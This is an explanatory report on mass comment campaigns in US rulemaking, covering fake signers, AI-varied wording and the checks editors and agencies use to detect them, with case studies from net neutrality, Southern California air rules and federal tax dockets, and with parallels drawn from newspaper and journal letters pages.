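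Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, thinks AI changes things for a different reason. He told Planning Magazine, in *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, that public comment used to take some effort, which showed officials that a person cared. He asked how an official can know what matters to the public if AI cuts that effort to nothing. The editors' record suggests that this loss began earlier than he implies, since a supporter who picked a letter from a menu in 2003 also made hardly any effort. But the editor could tell because the letter matched others, and AI removes that clue by varying the wording.

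In the same article, Dylan Plummer, a campaign adviser at the Sierra Club, feared that AI comments would make all comments less credible. That outcome is the pooling equilibrium again. The Sierra Club runs its own campaigns and needs officials to believe them.

### Help with wording is participation

Nina Mendelson, a law professor and another senior fellow of ACUS, rejects the assumption that a borrowed text is worth less. Brookings calls her a "notable exception" among observers, most of whom dismiss mass comments. She set out her reasons in her statement on the ACUS recommendation and in The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*:

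1. The statute invites views as well as data, so an agency cannot refuse to consider a comment because it expresses only a view.
2. Many rules involve values as well as technical facts. One example is how much a nearby accessible bathroom matters to the dignity of a wheelchair user. On such questions it can also matter who the commenter is.
3. Regulated companies have an outsized influence on rulemaking already, and ignoring individuals would add to it.
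4. Companies pay lawyers to draft their comments, and agencies still treat the views as the companies' own. They should treat an individual who uses a group's wording in the same way.
5. Therefore an agency should consider what real people sign, whoever chose the words, and should filter out false names and bots.

Mendelson does not mention newspapers, but her fourth step closely resembles Gary Schneeberger's defence of Focus on the Family's sample paragraphs as professional help. She wrote in 2021 about wording that groups suggest, and others have since applied similar reasoning to AI. Brookings gives the example of someone who believes fireworks can traumatise small children and pets and asks ChatGPT to organise that view into a comment to the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

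The Brennan Center essay also belongs partly in this camp. It would let agencies disregard comments that bots submit fraudulently, but would exempt form letters "when endorsed by actual humans" and AI help with drafting. It warns that agencies could lose repetition as a clue to fraud, but does not object to repetition itself.

California legislators have faced the same choice with Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, which would exclude AI systems from the "persons" entitled to take part in certain state and local proceedings. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), a staff analysis from June, observed that AI tools may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill because they thought it would create barriers without doing much about fraud. The analysis proposed amendments that would protect a person's own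 use of AI and make it unlawful to pretend that a real person had taken part.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, takes a different position in its memo on AI and regulation, *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry 2026). The memo opposes any ban on individuals' using AI to write or edit comments. It also supports mass comment campaigns that don't use AI, and it advises advocates to avoid vendors that use AI to generate comments until more is known about those vendors. Mendelson's comparison with lawyers does not obviously support treating campaigns that use AI differently from those that don't, since it is hard to see why a group that may give its members a paragraph to send may not give them a language model to write one.

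The comparison also has a weakness. A company's lawyer normally files one comment under the company's name, and nobody mistakes it for the work of thousands of people who each thought of it independently. Campaign letters can give that impression, which was Renee Loth's complaint at the Globe, and letters varied by AI give it more strongly than form letters do.

Mendelson treats a large volume of comments as a "yellow flag", a reason for an agency to investigate why people feel strongly, but she does not want agencies to decide by counting. When individuals wrote to the Department of Transportation in the 1990s to ask for switches to turn off their airbags, many had largely unfounded fears about the danger. The department convened focus groups and decided on a public information campaign instead of letting everyone deactivate the bags. The number of letters can therefore be informative even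 when the letters are wrong. But her view depends on real signers, because an organiser who invented the letters could have led the department to investigate a fear that nobody had.

Campaign firms defend themselves in similar terms. In 2025 Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the advocacy platform CiviClick for a campaign against Southern California rules on gas appliances. A sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, quoted him as wanting "real emails from real voters" and praising the company for putting technical language into plain terms. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said that most platforms "push standardized form letters" while his sent personalised messages. Canary Media reported that he later denied using AI in that campaign but confirmed that his company offers it to clients for personalising messages.

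Both men make their living from such campaigns. Klink is also a partner in a large lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. Government Technology reported that he did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who had paid for the campaign. He also said in the sponsored article that CiviClick had guaranteed its results, which would be odd if the company was only helping people say what they thought.

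None of this proves that the letters were insincere. By Mendelson's standard, the defence depends on whether the people named had agreed to the emails, and some of them told the air agency that they knew nothing about them. Her comparison with lawyers also assumes that everyone can see who the client is, so a hidden sponsor has a weaker claim to the same treatment.

### Where the views part

The three views differ on six questions. Most people who hold them never discuss editors, so the answers in the first row extend their reasoning to the letters page.

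| Question | The precedent holds | The precedent breaks | Help with wording is participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do editors' checks survive AI? | The useful one does: deal with an argument once, however many people send it | Searching for copied phrases does not | Asking the signer does; the demand for original wording was a mistake |
| What has happened in dockets so far? | Clutter and expense, with little harm to rules | Officials caught the crude fakes and may have missed better ones | Many real people commented, and fakes gave them a bad name |
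| Do numbers sway decisions? | They should not, and seldom do | They can, which is why people fake them | They can rightly prompt an agency to look further, but should not settle the matter |
| Can anyone trace varied wording? | Partly, at greater expense | Not reliably | It matters little if the signers are real |
| Can agencies check signers? | Barriers to bots are usually enough, because names seldom affect the outcome | Only in part, so agencies also need hearings and surveys | They must try, without frightening people off |
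| What may an agency set aside? | Repetition and bare preference, once staff have looked for arguments | Fraudulent bot submissions, if legislators change the law to allow it | False and bot comments, but never a real person's borrowed words |

Whether the number of comments influences agencies affects the answers to most of the other questions. If volume seldom influences an agency, an untraceable campaign is mainly a burden on staff. If it does, such a campaign could change a rule, and checking signers is worth considerable effort and expense. The last question is partly legal, so evidence about campaigns cannot settle it.

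The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments from two Federal Communications Commission proceedings through a commercial AI-text detector, which classified 131 as fully human-written and two as fully AI-generated. These results provide little evidence about mass comment campaigns, because neither proceeding had attracted one and most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations.

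An official would also treat the birdwatching club's 4,000 AI-varied letters differently under each view. Someone who agreed with Brookings would look through them for facts about wetlands and answer each point once. A reader of the Brennan Center essay would worry about telling them apart from the consultant's invented supporters. Mendelson would want the agency to acknowledge that 4,000 people hold this view and to answer them at least briefly. Public Citizen would presumably have advised the club beforehand to send an ordinary form letter, which is what the editors refused to print.

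## Do editors' checks still work on letters written with AI?

Newspapers and scholarly journals now receive letters written with the same AI tools that an organiser could use to fill a rulemaking docket with comments, so their editors' experience tests the precedent more directly than the campaigns of 2003 do. Newspaper editors have mostly struggled, because many refuse AI text but cannot reliably detect it. Journal editors have caught some heavy users of AI, largely because those writers wanted credit and kept signing their own names.

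### A small paper's honour system

The East Hampton Star, a weekly paper on Long Island, wrote about AI-written letters three times in the first half of 2026. The first piece, a February editorial titled *A.I. in the Letters* (2026), argued that anyone who passes off a machine-written letter as original "betrays the spirit of the open forum". Staff had run one suspiciously wordy letter through three commercial AI-text detectors, and all three classed it as entirely AI. Of the other letters they tested that week, one was classed as partly AI and the rest as human-written.

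The editors were used to ghostwriters, especially around elections. After years of handling the mail, they could recognise certain writers' "voices" in letters signed by other people. They disliked ghostwriting but accepted it as an unavoidable tradition, whereas they saw AI text as closer to plagiarism. Even so, they did not want to police their readers, and asked for an honour code under which people would send only their own work, "neither written by another person nor a machine".

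By May the problem was getting worse, according to *The Mast-Head* (2026), a staff column in The East Hampton Star. Detectors had become less helpful, since one might score a text as 100 percent AI and another might score the same text at 30 percent. One writer was indignant when the columnist challenged her, then explained that she had fed her own notes into the program and insisted that the result was her own work. The columnist did not know what to do with letters that were only partly machine-written, and conceded that some AI letters would slip through. In February the paper had relied on honour because it did not want to police its readers, but by May it was doing so because it doubted that it could police them.

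The policy had changed again four weeks later. In June, the columnist described in The East Hampton Star's *The Mast-Head* (2026) how suspect letters were run through several detectors. If any detector estimated that AI wrote more than a quarter of a letter, the columnist told the writer and asked for an original or a revision. Because the detectors disagree, acting on the highest score will catch more AI letters but also accuse more people who wrote their own. A newspaper can accept more false accusations because the accused can send another letter, but an agency could hardly return thousands of comments for rewriting.

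This paper is closer to an agency than most newspapers are in that it prints every letter that is original, has not appeared elsewhere and raises no legal problem, so it cannot quietly leave out a doubtful one. According to the June column, it also accepted letters based on shared talking points, even if they made the same points in the same order, as long as the wording was unique. When two people sent the same letter that week and neither admitted copying it, the paper printed the one that arrived first and rejected the other.

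The check for repeated wording therefore still caught a word-for-word copy. Letters varied by AI would satisfy the rule on talking points, and only the detectors could catch them.

### Other papers' rules, and what gets past them

Several newspapers have written bans on AI-written submissions. Deseret News' *Submit a letter to the editor or op-ed* lets contributors use AI for research and brainstorming but refuses opinion pieces "even if only a few sentences are AI-generated". The paper also asks for a full name and contact details, and typically prints no more than one letter per writer every 30 days. The Manchester Mirror's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* treats a public official's AI-written statement as worthless because it doesn't correspond to anything inside a person. The Mirror invites anyone who needs help writing a piece to ask its staff, so it accepts help with wording as long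 as a person provides it.

Large papers mostly have a similar policy on op-eds, which are longer opinion articles by outside contributors. In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal defended an op-ed that the financier Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI. Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, then asked opinion editors at 24 US newspapers whether they would do the same. None of those who answered would, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*, a summary that an AI drafted and Abu-Fadel edited. The Los Angeles Times allows AI for research but not for text, and USA Today allows it only for basic spelling and grammar checks.

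The editors were less confident about enforcement. Megan Schrader of the Denver Post screens letters and columns with a detector but is certain her paper has published AI text without knowing it. Helen Jung of The Oregonian has tried detectors and does not find them especially reliable. She also found it hard to justify forbidding ordinary contributors to polish their prose with AI when newspapers already run op-eds that communications staff write or heavily edit for executives and officials. Mendelson makes much the same argument about companies and their lawyers. Jung still objected to having AI produce the argument or the draft.

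The Journal's defence also partly resembles Mendelson's view. Its editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, said what matters is whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument", and whether the author has the standing and credibility to make it. Most people who comment on a rule could not meet the second condition, and they are not legally required to.

In *This letter is ‘100% human generated.’ But others?*, a reader named Ward told the Marblehead Current in Massachusetts that he had noticed an increase over about a week in letters that three detectors agreed were entirely AI-generated. Ward uses AI for editing and research. To show why he was worried, he asked a model to defend clubbing baby seals on liberal principles, and it produced a fluent sentence about protecting Inuit hunters. He expected to see more bad ideas in well-written letters now that AI makes writing them take no effort,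 and he asked whether the paper should check letters and disclose how much of each was AI-generated. The detectors' agreement does not prove that they were right.

A ban alone does not appear to keep AI text out of the most prestigious opinion pages. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Semafor used Pangram, a commercial detector, to test 310 guest pieces published over a month in The New York Times, The Washington Post and the Journal. Pangram labelled ten of them as AI and another 40 as partly AI. The Times prohibits AI in drafting guest essays, and the Post makes guest writers confirm that they did not use it, yet 29 of the 50 flagged pieces appeared in those two papers.

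One of the Post's pieces, by the Dartmouth provost Santiago Schnell, scored 100 percent. Schnell said he had based it on his own thinking and used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He also cited evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him. An editor trying to settle the matter would have only the score and the writer's account to go on.

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, made a much larger count with the same detector, whose developers were among the authors. They ran 186,000 articles from about 1,500 papers through it, all published online between June and September 2025, and it flagged about 9 percent as wholly or partly AI-generated. They also tested nearly 45,000 opinion pieces from the Times, the Post and the Journal, going back to August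 2022:

- The flagged share of opinion pieces rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025.
- In the summer of 2025 it stood at about 4.6 percent, against 0.7 percent for news articles in the same three papers.
- Most of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and AI text.
- Most of their authors were occasional guests, while several veteran columnists used almost no AI.

Like letter writers, the guests are outsiders whose usual prose the editor may not know. But the researchers did not sample readers' letters as a category, and the opinion pieces averaged more than a thousand tokens (words or parts of words), far longer than the letters the Times prints. The obituaries may be the closest thing in the audit to readers' mail. Pangram often flagged them, and the researchers thought that families might have drafted some with AI.

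All these counts cover pieces that editors accepted. They show that AI text gets through, but not what share of it editors stop, because nobody counted the rejected submissions.

### Letters to scientific journals

Scholarly journals print letters too, usually comments on papers they have recently published. They typically do not send letters for peer review, so a letter is a quick way to get into print. According to McGill University, researchers list letters among their publications to boost their reputations.

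In the summer of 2025 Carlos Chaccour, a physician, and Matthew Rudd, a statistician, published a paper on malaria control in The New England Journal of Medicine. Two days later the journal showed them a well-written letter that raised "robust objections". The letter cited their earlier work for claims that work did not support, and since AI is known to fabricate references, they suspected AI had written it. According to Science's *Letters to scientific journals surge as ‘prolific debutante’ authors likely use AI* (2025), they then found that the letter's last author, a physician in Qatar, had published no letters in 2024 and more than 80 in 2025, in journals covering 58 topics. The journal did not publish the malaria letter.

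Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues, in *Robot pen pals*, then looked for the same pattern in the records of more than 730,000 letters from 2005 to September 2025 in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. They picked out "prolific debutantes", authors whose combined output had been in the bottom 5 percent up to 2022 and rose to the top 5 percent in 2023–2025. The fastest-growing group of authors had published at least ten letters in the first year they published any.

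Science reported that nearly 8,000 authors made this jump. They were 3 percent of the authors active from 2023 to 2025 but wrote 22 percent of the letters, almost 23,000 in all. The Lancet printed 175 of their letters and The New England Journal of Medicine printed 122. Other authors' share of the letters fell. The average author's output barely changed over 20 years, rising from 1.16 letters a year to 1.34, so a general increase in letter writing does not explain the surge.

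The timing points to AI but doesn't prove it. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the researchers' measures of concentration rose sharply from 2023. But any three-year period will include some writers who were inactive before it, and the number of letters had also jumped in 2013, when the index changed its rules, and in 2020, with the pandemic. The researchers judged it too difficult to run a detector on the whole collection, so they tested 81 letters by the author in Qatar, which averaged 80 on a 100-point scale of likely AI use. For comparison, 74 letters that another prolific writer had published in the late 2000s averaged zero. These results strengthen the case against only one author, whom the researchers had chosen because he already looked suspicious. Chaccour and colleagues concluded only that the growth "seems attributable" to generative AI.

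The editors of PRiMER, a journal of medical education research, met a similar case that summer. In *An Emerging Issue in Journal Publishing*, Morley, Kost and colleagues (2025) describe a letter about a paper published a few weeks earlier. It struck the editor in chief as more critical and incisive than most letters, yet it dwelt on limitations that the paper had already acknowledged. The letter's authors had signed the journal's statement that they had not used generative AI. Estimates of the AI content from three detectors ranged from 46 to 100 percent. The editors then looked up the letter's authors on ORCID, a registry where researchers list their publications, and found nearly 100 highly critical letters across a broad range of fields. They published the case to warn other journals, but did not report what happened to the letter.

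The signed statement did not help in that case, and such statements seem to do little for journals in general. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) compared the rules at 5,114 journals against more than five million papers and reached the conclusion in its title. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* cites a check of 196 articles in ten orthopaedic journals, all of which required authors to disclose AI use. The check detected AI text in about 90 percent of the articles, but only 1 percent disclosed any. Some of that gap may come from detectors that misclassify heavily edited prose, or from authors who were unsure what counted as use.

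Checking the substance of a letter has worked better. According to *The crisis of manufactured scholarship*, people produce these letters by pasting a paper into a language model and asking for faults. The model returns stock complaints, such as that the confidence intervals are wide, even in a small study of patients where wide intervals are unavoidable. An editor who knows the field can see that the complaint does not fit. Seth Leopold, who edits *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, received 43 letters in the first half of 2025, more than in any previous full year, and a detector flagged 21 of them. He told *Science* that he and his colleagues now ask anyone whose submission is flagged for a verifiable quotation from every source cited.

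That takes a small staff a good deal of time, and editors who run short of it may fall back on cruder methods. At an editors' panel recorded in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), Hswen feared that overwhelmed editors would rely on authors they already knew and overlook newcomers. Agency staff under similar pressure might rely on the trade associations and law firms whose comments they read every year. That would give regulated companies more of the influence that worries Mendelson.

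### What a comment campaign would give away

The journal letter writers gave themselves away most clearly by publishing so much under one name. They could not avoid this, because a letter under somebody else's name adds nothing to a CV. A comment campaign doesn't need to put many comments under one name. Each of the birdwatching club's 4,000 members would sign once, and so would each of the consultant's invented supporters, so a search by name would find nothing odd about either group.

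False references could expose a campaign only if its letters cited sources, and a comment that merely opposes draining wetlands has none to check. If a campaign did supply studies and figures, agency staff could ask for quotations as Leopold does, at least for the few comments that mattered. Errors may well be common in such material. Russell and colleagues reported in the 2026 version of their audit that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written news to contain hallucinated claims. An invented study would show that a comment is unreliable, but the person who signed it may still exist and hold the view.

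Writing that does not sound like the person who signed it is an even weaker clue in a rulemaking docket. The Long Island editors could recognise ghostwriters because they had read the same people's letters for years, but an official usually has nothing else by a one-time commenter. The official could compare a comment with what commenters of that kind normally write, as the PRiMER editor did with letters. Polished prose from a birdwatcher might then look suspicious, even if she had only asked a chatbot to tidy up an opinion she sincerely held.

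The Globe's old practice of asking signers whether they had written their letters is also less effective now. It would still expose a letter sent under someone else's name, but the woman in East Hampton who fed her notes into a program would have sincerely answered yes.

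## Comment campaigns with false names or AI wording so far

The woman in East Hampton stood by her letter when a columnist challenged it, but several people whose names appeared on recent emails to California air regulators told officials or reporters that they had not written or approved them. Investigators have documented false names in a number of comment campaigns, one of them enormous. They have found much less proof that campaigns use AI to word their comments, even where the firm involved advertises AI tools.

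### The net neutrality docket

The largest known case is about five years older than ChatGPT. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules. In May 2021 the New York attorney general, Letitia James, published a report on the comments that the commission had received. Her office counted more than 22 million and found that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*. Three groups account for almost all the fakes:

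| Who made them | Position on the repeal | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors for Broadband for America, an industry group | For | More than 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old in California | Against | More than 7.7 million |
| Unknown | Against | More than 1.6 million |

Slightly more of the fake comments therefore opposed the repeal than supported it. Many comments in the third group gave mailing addresses outside the United States, and the office did not identify their origin.

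Broadband for America, whose website listed AT&T and Comcast among its members, spent $4.2 million on its share, or less than 50 cents a comment. Pierce's figure of $8.2 million probably covers more of the campaign. Half a million fake letters also went to Congress. According to internal documents that the office obtained, the organisers wanted an appearance of "widespread grassroots support" that would give the commission's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. People who need cover have usually already decided, so the organisers may have cared more about helping Pai defend his decision than about persuading him.

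The names came from lead generators, firms that collect consumers' contact details and sell them. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* traced one chain of contractors. A political consultancy working for Broadband for America passed the job to a second company, which gave it to a small advertising firm in California. The firm said it would place adverts online and ask people for permission to comment in their names. It then claimed that more than 1.5 million people had agreed, but none had. It had copied about 1.4 million names from records stolen in a data breach and posted online. It took most of the others from information it had supplied a year earlier for a different proceeding at the same commission.

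The attorney general's office concluded that the campaign's organisers had ignored red flags. It did not accuse the broadband companies of breaking New York law because it found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud". Three layers of contractors stood between the companies and the stolen names, so such knowledge would be hard to prove even if the companies had it.

The fraud came to light in stages. Repeated wording and bulk filing had made the docket look suspicious. In 2019, BuzzFeed's reporters investigated the comments against net neutrality and identified the advertising firm as LCX Digital. The attorney general's office added the industry's internal documents, a kind of evidence that no letters editor had. Its report came out more than three years after the repeal.

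Three lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, produced over 5.3 million fake comments and settled with the office in 2021 for a combined total of more than $4.4 million. Fluent and React2Media had used the same methods on other agencies, lawmakers and public officials, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient also settled in 2023, for a combined $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). LCX and Lead ID had each fabricated responses for 1.5 million consumers, according to The Independent, and Ifficient had supplied more than 840,000.

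The six firms' payments total about $5 million, more than the industry group had spent on the comments. But the contractors bore that cost, and the sponsors got the repeal they wanted. A future sponsor might conclude that the legal risk falls mainly on whoever supplies the names.

### Southern California's gas appliance rules

The fullest recent account of a suspect campaign concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, a local agency that regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. The federal rulemaking statute does not apply to the district. A 13-member board votes on its rules, and a campaign can email the members directly, so they may read a message that has not gone through staff who sort comments by argument.

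In June 2025 the board considered two rules on furnaces and water heaters that had been in development for nearly two years. Manufacturers, distributors and installers of new gas appliances would have paid fees starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. The rules also set targets for electric heat pumps to make up 30 percent of heater sales by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036, according to Canary Media. Consumers could still have bought gas appliances. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

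An item on the board's agenda usually attracts fewer than ten comments. This one attracted more than 20,000 opposing messages through CiviClick, a platform that the consultant Matt Klink had hired. The figure appears in public records, and the district's staff and CiviClick confirmed it. Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said his company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database. If both numbers are right, about one in 25 of the people contacted sent a message, so the total alone does not show that anyone invented supporters.

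The district's staff had other reasons for suspicion. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. This could be innocent, since a platform may send mail for many users, but staff could not tell from the address who had written each message.

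The district's cybersecurity team then contacted 172 of the people named on the messages. Only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about the one in their name. The three denials are good evidence that some of the campaign's comments used people's names without their knowledge, but the district said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

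It is not known whether or how the campaign used AI. CiviClick advertises AI help with writing messages, but the Los Angeles Times could not establish what part AI played. Clevinger denies using it in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, told Canary Media that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial.

The evidence supports only the claim that the messages came through a platform with AI features, but some accounts call them AI-generated. A Government Technology headline does so, although the article itself says it is not clear how the campaign used AI. A Sierra Club press release, published by CleanTechnica as *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026), refers to "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments". Comparing the texts would show whether their wording varied, but not necessarily whether a language model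 had varied it.

The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five and sent them back to a committee. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, and Klink said in the sponsored article about his campaign that they had made "a massive difference". The agency's spokeswoman could not say whether the emails had affected the vote. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so the campaign could have affected the outcome by persuading only a few members.

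But the members were under pressure from several other directions:

- Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's US attorney in the region, had warned in the preceding weeks that his office would go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.
- A federal appeals court had struck down the city of Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023.
- The Southern California Gas Company and its allies had urged mayors and other officials to write, testify and pass resolutions against the rules. Canary Media reported that some of the information they spread was misleading.
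- By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups were opposed.
- About 250 people took part in the meeting, online or in person, and many of the opponents were worried about the cost of new appliances and home upgrades.

The gas company defended its part in this as an ordinary contribution to rulemaking, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*. BizFed, a business group, wanted a delay so that residents could learn what the rules would cost. Some real people evidently did object to the rules. An outsider cannot separate the effect of the emails from that of a threatened federal lawsuit, and some members may have opposed the rules from the start.

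In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) said it was not known who had funded the campaign, whose identities it had used without consent, or whether anyone had broken the law. Twenty-two state and local elected officials made a similar request in March. When Canary Media reported on the case that month, no formal investigation had begun. The agency was considering a "more aggressive" check of the comments and a secure portal for future ones.

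### Smaller cases in the Bay Area and elsewhere

A campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area involved far fewer messages but produced more confirmed denials. The Bay Area Air District was considering rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Its board members received emails that cited the cost to homeowners and asked for more study of the economic effects. The emails came through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features, on behalf of a coalition organised by the Bay Area Council, a business group.

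The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors utilities and fossil fuel companies, obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle then confirmed that at least ten were sent in people's names without their consent, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." Comments in a federal docket are normally public, but these emails went privately to board members, so nobody outside the agency could compare them until the institute asked for copies.

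Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, goes further and says that dozens of the letters, including all 85, were not the work of concerned locals. The ten confirmed cases do not establish that, because some of the other emails may have come from residents who used the platform willingly, as people used the Republican National Committee's website in 2003. Speak4's advertising is no better evidence of AI wording than CiviClick's.

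Green found that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, when the council was campaigning against the rules. The payment came after the emails, which the Chronicle had exposed by March. The council's spokesman did not answer questions about the payment's purpose, and Chevron did not comment. That spring the district's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year, and the council claimed victory. The emails may have contributed to the recommendation, but the timing does not prove it.

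Two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails that appeared to come from constituents and supported a gas pipeline. The constituents replied that they had not sent any emails. The commissioners had unintentionally done what an editor does by telephoning a letter writer to confirm authorship. Canary Media, citing a 2025 report by E&E News, linked the emails to CiviClick. Whether AI wrote any of them is unknown here too.

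SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) described similar complaints in Ohio about "seemingly fake" public feedback against renewable energy. That feedback may still have come from real opponents of wind or solar farms.

In 2026, Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments in favour of the Trump administration's proposed rule on 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026), which summarised the findings, reported that some of the comments bore the names of dead people. A comment in a dead person's name is falsely attributed whatever its wording. But a few such names do not show how many of the other commenters were real, or who or what wrote the text.

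### AI wording in two tax dockets

The best evidence of AI wording in federal rulemaking comes from a docket in which some commenters volunteered that they had used AI. In *Tax Regulations* (July 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined how the Treasury Department and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) write tax rules. Most tax rules draw few comments. Of ten proposals that the auditors picked at random, half had received 11 comments or fewer, and only one had received more than 129.

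Officials pointed the auditors to two much busier dockets, both from 2023:

| Proposed rule | Comments posted | What organisers or commenters did |
|---|---|---|
| Digital asset transactions | 44,821 | Some commenters reported using AI to write their comments |
| Tax credit for clean hydrogen | 29,989 | Interest groups gave their members templates |

The auditors confirmed that some of the digital asset commenters had said they used AI, but did not estimate how many others had used it without saying so. Other commenters complained that AI submissions had "spammed" the agency and would make it harder for officials to hear them.

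The two dockets allow a rough comparison between AI-written comments and ordinary form letters. IRS officials said both kinds of campaign add to their work. Template letters leave them with many identical or nearly identical texts to review. AI writes a different comment for each person even when everyone is making the same point, and officials said they must consider and address every unique comment, whoever or whatever wrote it. An organiser who switches from templates to AI may therefore give an agency more to read but no new arguments.

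Neither campaign delayed its rule much. Officials told the auditors that the number of comments had not substantially changed their timetable and that they had enough staff at the time. The agencies issued the digital asset regulations in 2024 and the hydrogen rule in January 2025. This fits the consultants' view that agencies can cope, and not Brookings' worry that varied comments would slow down rulemaking. But two dockets are a small test, and a larger campaign might have caused more delay.

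The IRS also had few tools for handling such comments. It had bought software for lawsuits that could find duplicate and near-duplicate comments. The software helped with the digital asset docket, but officials had used it on only about five proposed rules. They sometimes found it slower than sorting by hand because uploading comments and setting up accounts took time. In January 2026 they said they had no way to identify comments written with AI. The agency's handbook did not mention AI or mass mail campaigns.

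The auditors recommended that the IRS adopt policies for identifying, documenting and handling mass comments, including those written with AI. Treasury disagreed, saying its guidelines were deliberately flexible and reflected extensive experience with mass comments. The auditors answered that the handbook contained no specific guidance on the subject. Treasury reasonably points out that both rules were finished, but officials who cannot recognise AI wording would have trouble knowing how much of it they have already handled.

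### Where the cases fall in the grid

Most of these campaigns are easier to place by signer than by wording:

| Campaign | Signers | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | About 18 million fakes, many in real people's names | Largely copied, with some words swapped |
| Southern California, 2025 | Two confirmed, three denied, the rest unknown | AI use denied by the firm and unproven |
| Bay Area emails | At least ten without consent, the rest unclear | AI use alleged |
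| North Carolina pipeline emails | Some denied sending them | AI use unknown |
| 401(k) rule, 2026 | Some dead | AI use unknown |
| Clean hydrogen, 2023 | Members of interest groups, presumably willing | Templates |
| Digital assets, 2023 | Apparently real | AI used by some commenters |

The fake net neutrality comments mostly belong with the copied, falsely attributed comments, and the hydrogen letters are form letters. The digital asset comments come closest to AI-varied letters, although a person who asks a chatbot for help without an organiser's involvement is not part of a campaign. The other four include false names and could belong in either column.

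None of the campaigns in the table has been shown to combine false names with AI wording, which is what the Brennan Center fears most. Max Weiss's 1,000 machine-written comments on Medicaid came close, but he was running a test and told officials about it himself. Campaigns that combine the two may still be rare. They may also be escaping notice, because the known cases were exposed through repeated text, suspicious records or people who denied signing. An organiser who varied the wording and invented the signers would leave no real people to complain.

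### Why a test of small dockets says little

A detector could check every comment for AI wording, without anyone having to complain first. The Technology Policy Institute tried this on two proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission. One, on replacing old telephone networks with internet technology, had 61 comments. The other, on satellites and other space services, had 83. The detector, Pangram, found some sign of AI in 13 comments and classified two of those, one in each proceeding, as fully AI-generated.

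Pangram also scored overlapping passages within the comments, and flagged 45 of 972 in the telephone proceeding and 11 of 919 in the satellite one. In a filing by the satellite company Embratel, the first seven passages, which included the company's background and its position on foreign ownership, scored 4 percent or less. Most of the later passages, on matters such as the spacing of satellites and the reporting of their orbits, scored above 50 percent. The institute thought lawyers had written the core of the filing and used AI for more routine parts. It saw little problem with such help, and had Claude write the post that announced the results.

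These proceedings were poor places to look for a mass campaign. The companies and trade groups that commented wanted the agency to accept detailed arguments about licences and networks. One good filing can oblige the agency to respond, so a company gains little from sending a thousand versions. Companies also sign in their own names and have reputations with the agency to protect. Someone trying to simulate public anger would choose a rule the public has heard of.

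Campaigns are also concentrated in very few dockets, so a researcher who picked two proceedings at random would almost certainly miss them. The auditors' random sample of ten tax rules missed both of the busy ones. The digital asset docket would be a better place for such a test, because some commenters there said they had used AI, and a researcher could at least check how many of their comments the detector flagged.

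### Growth that began before AI

The number of comments is easier to measure than their authorship, and it rose steeply long before language models could write them. Marcum and Paine give these averages for comments published on Regulations.gov:

| Period | Average per year |
|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | About 46,000 |
| 2008–2015 | About 279,000 |
| 2016–2025 | 1.52 million |

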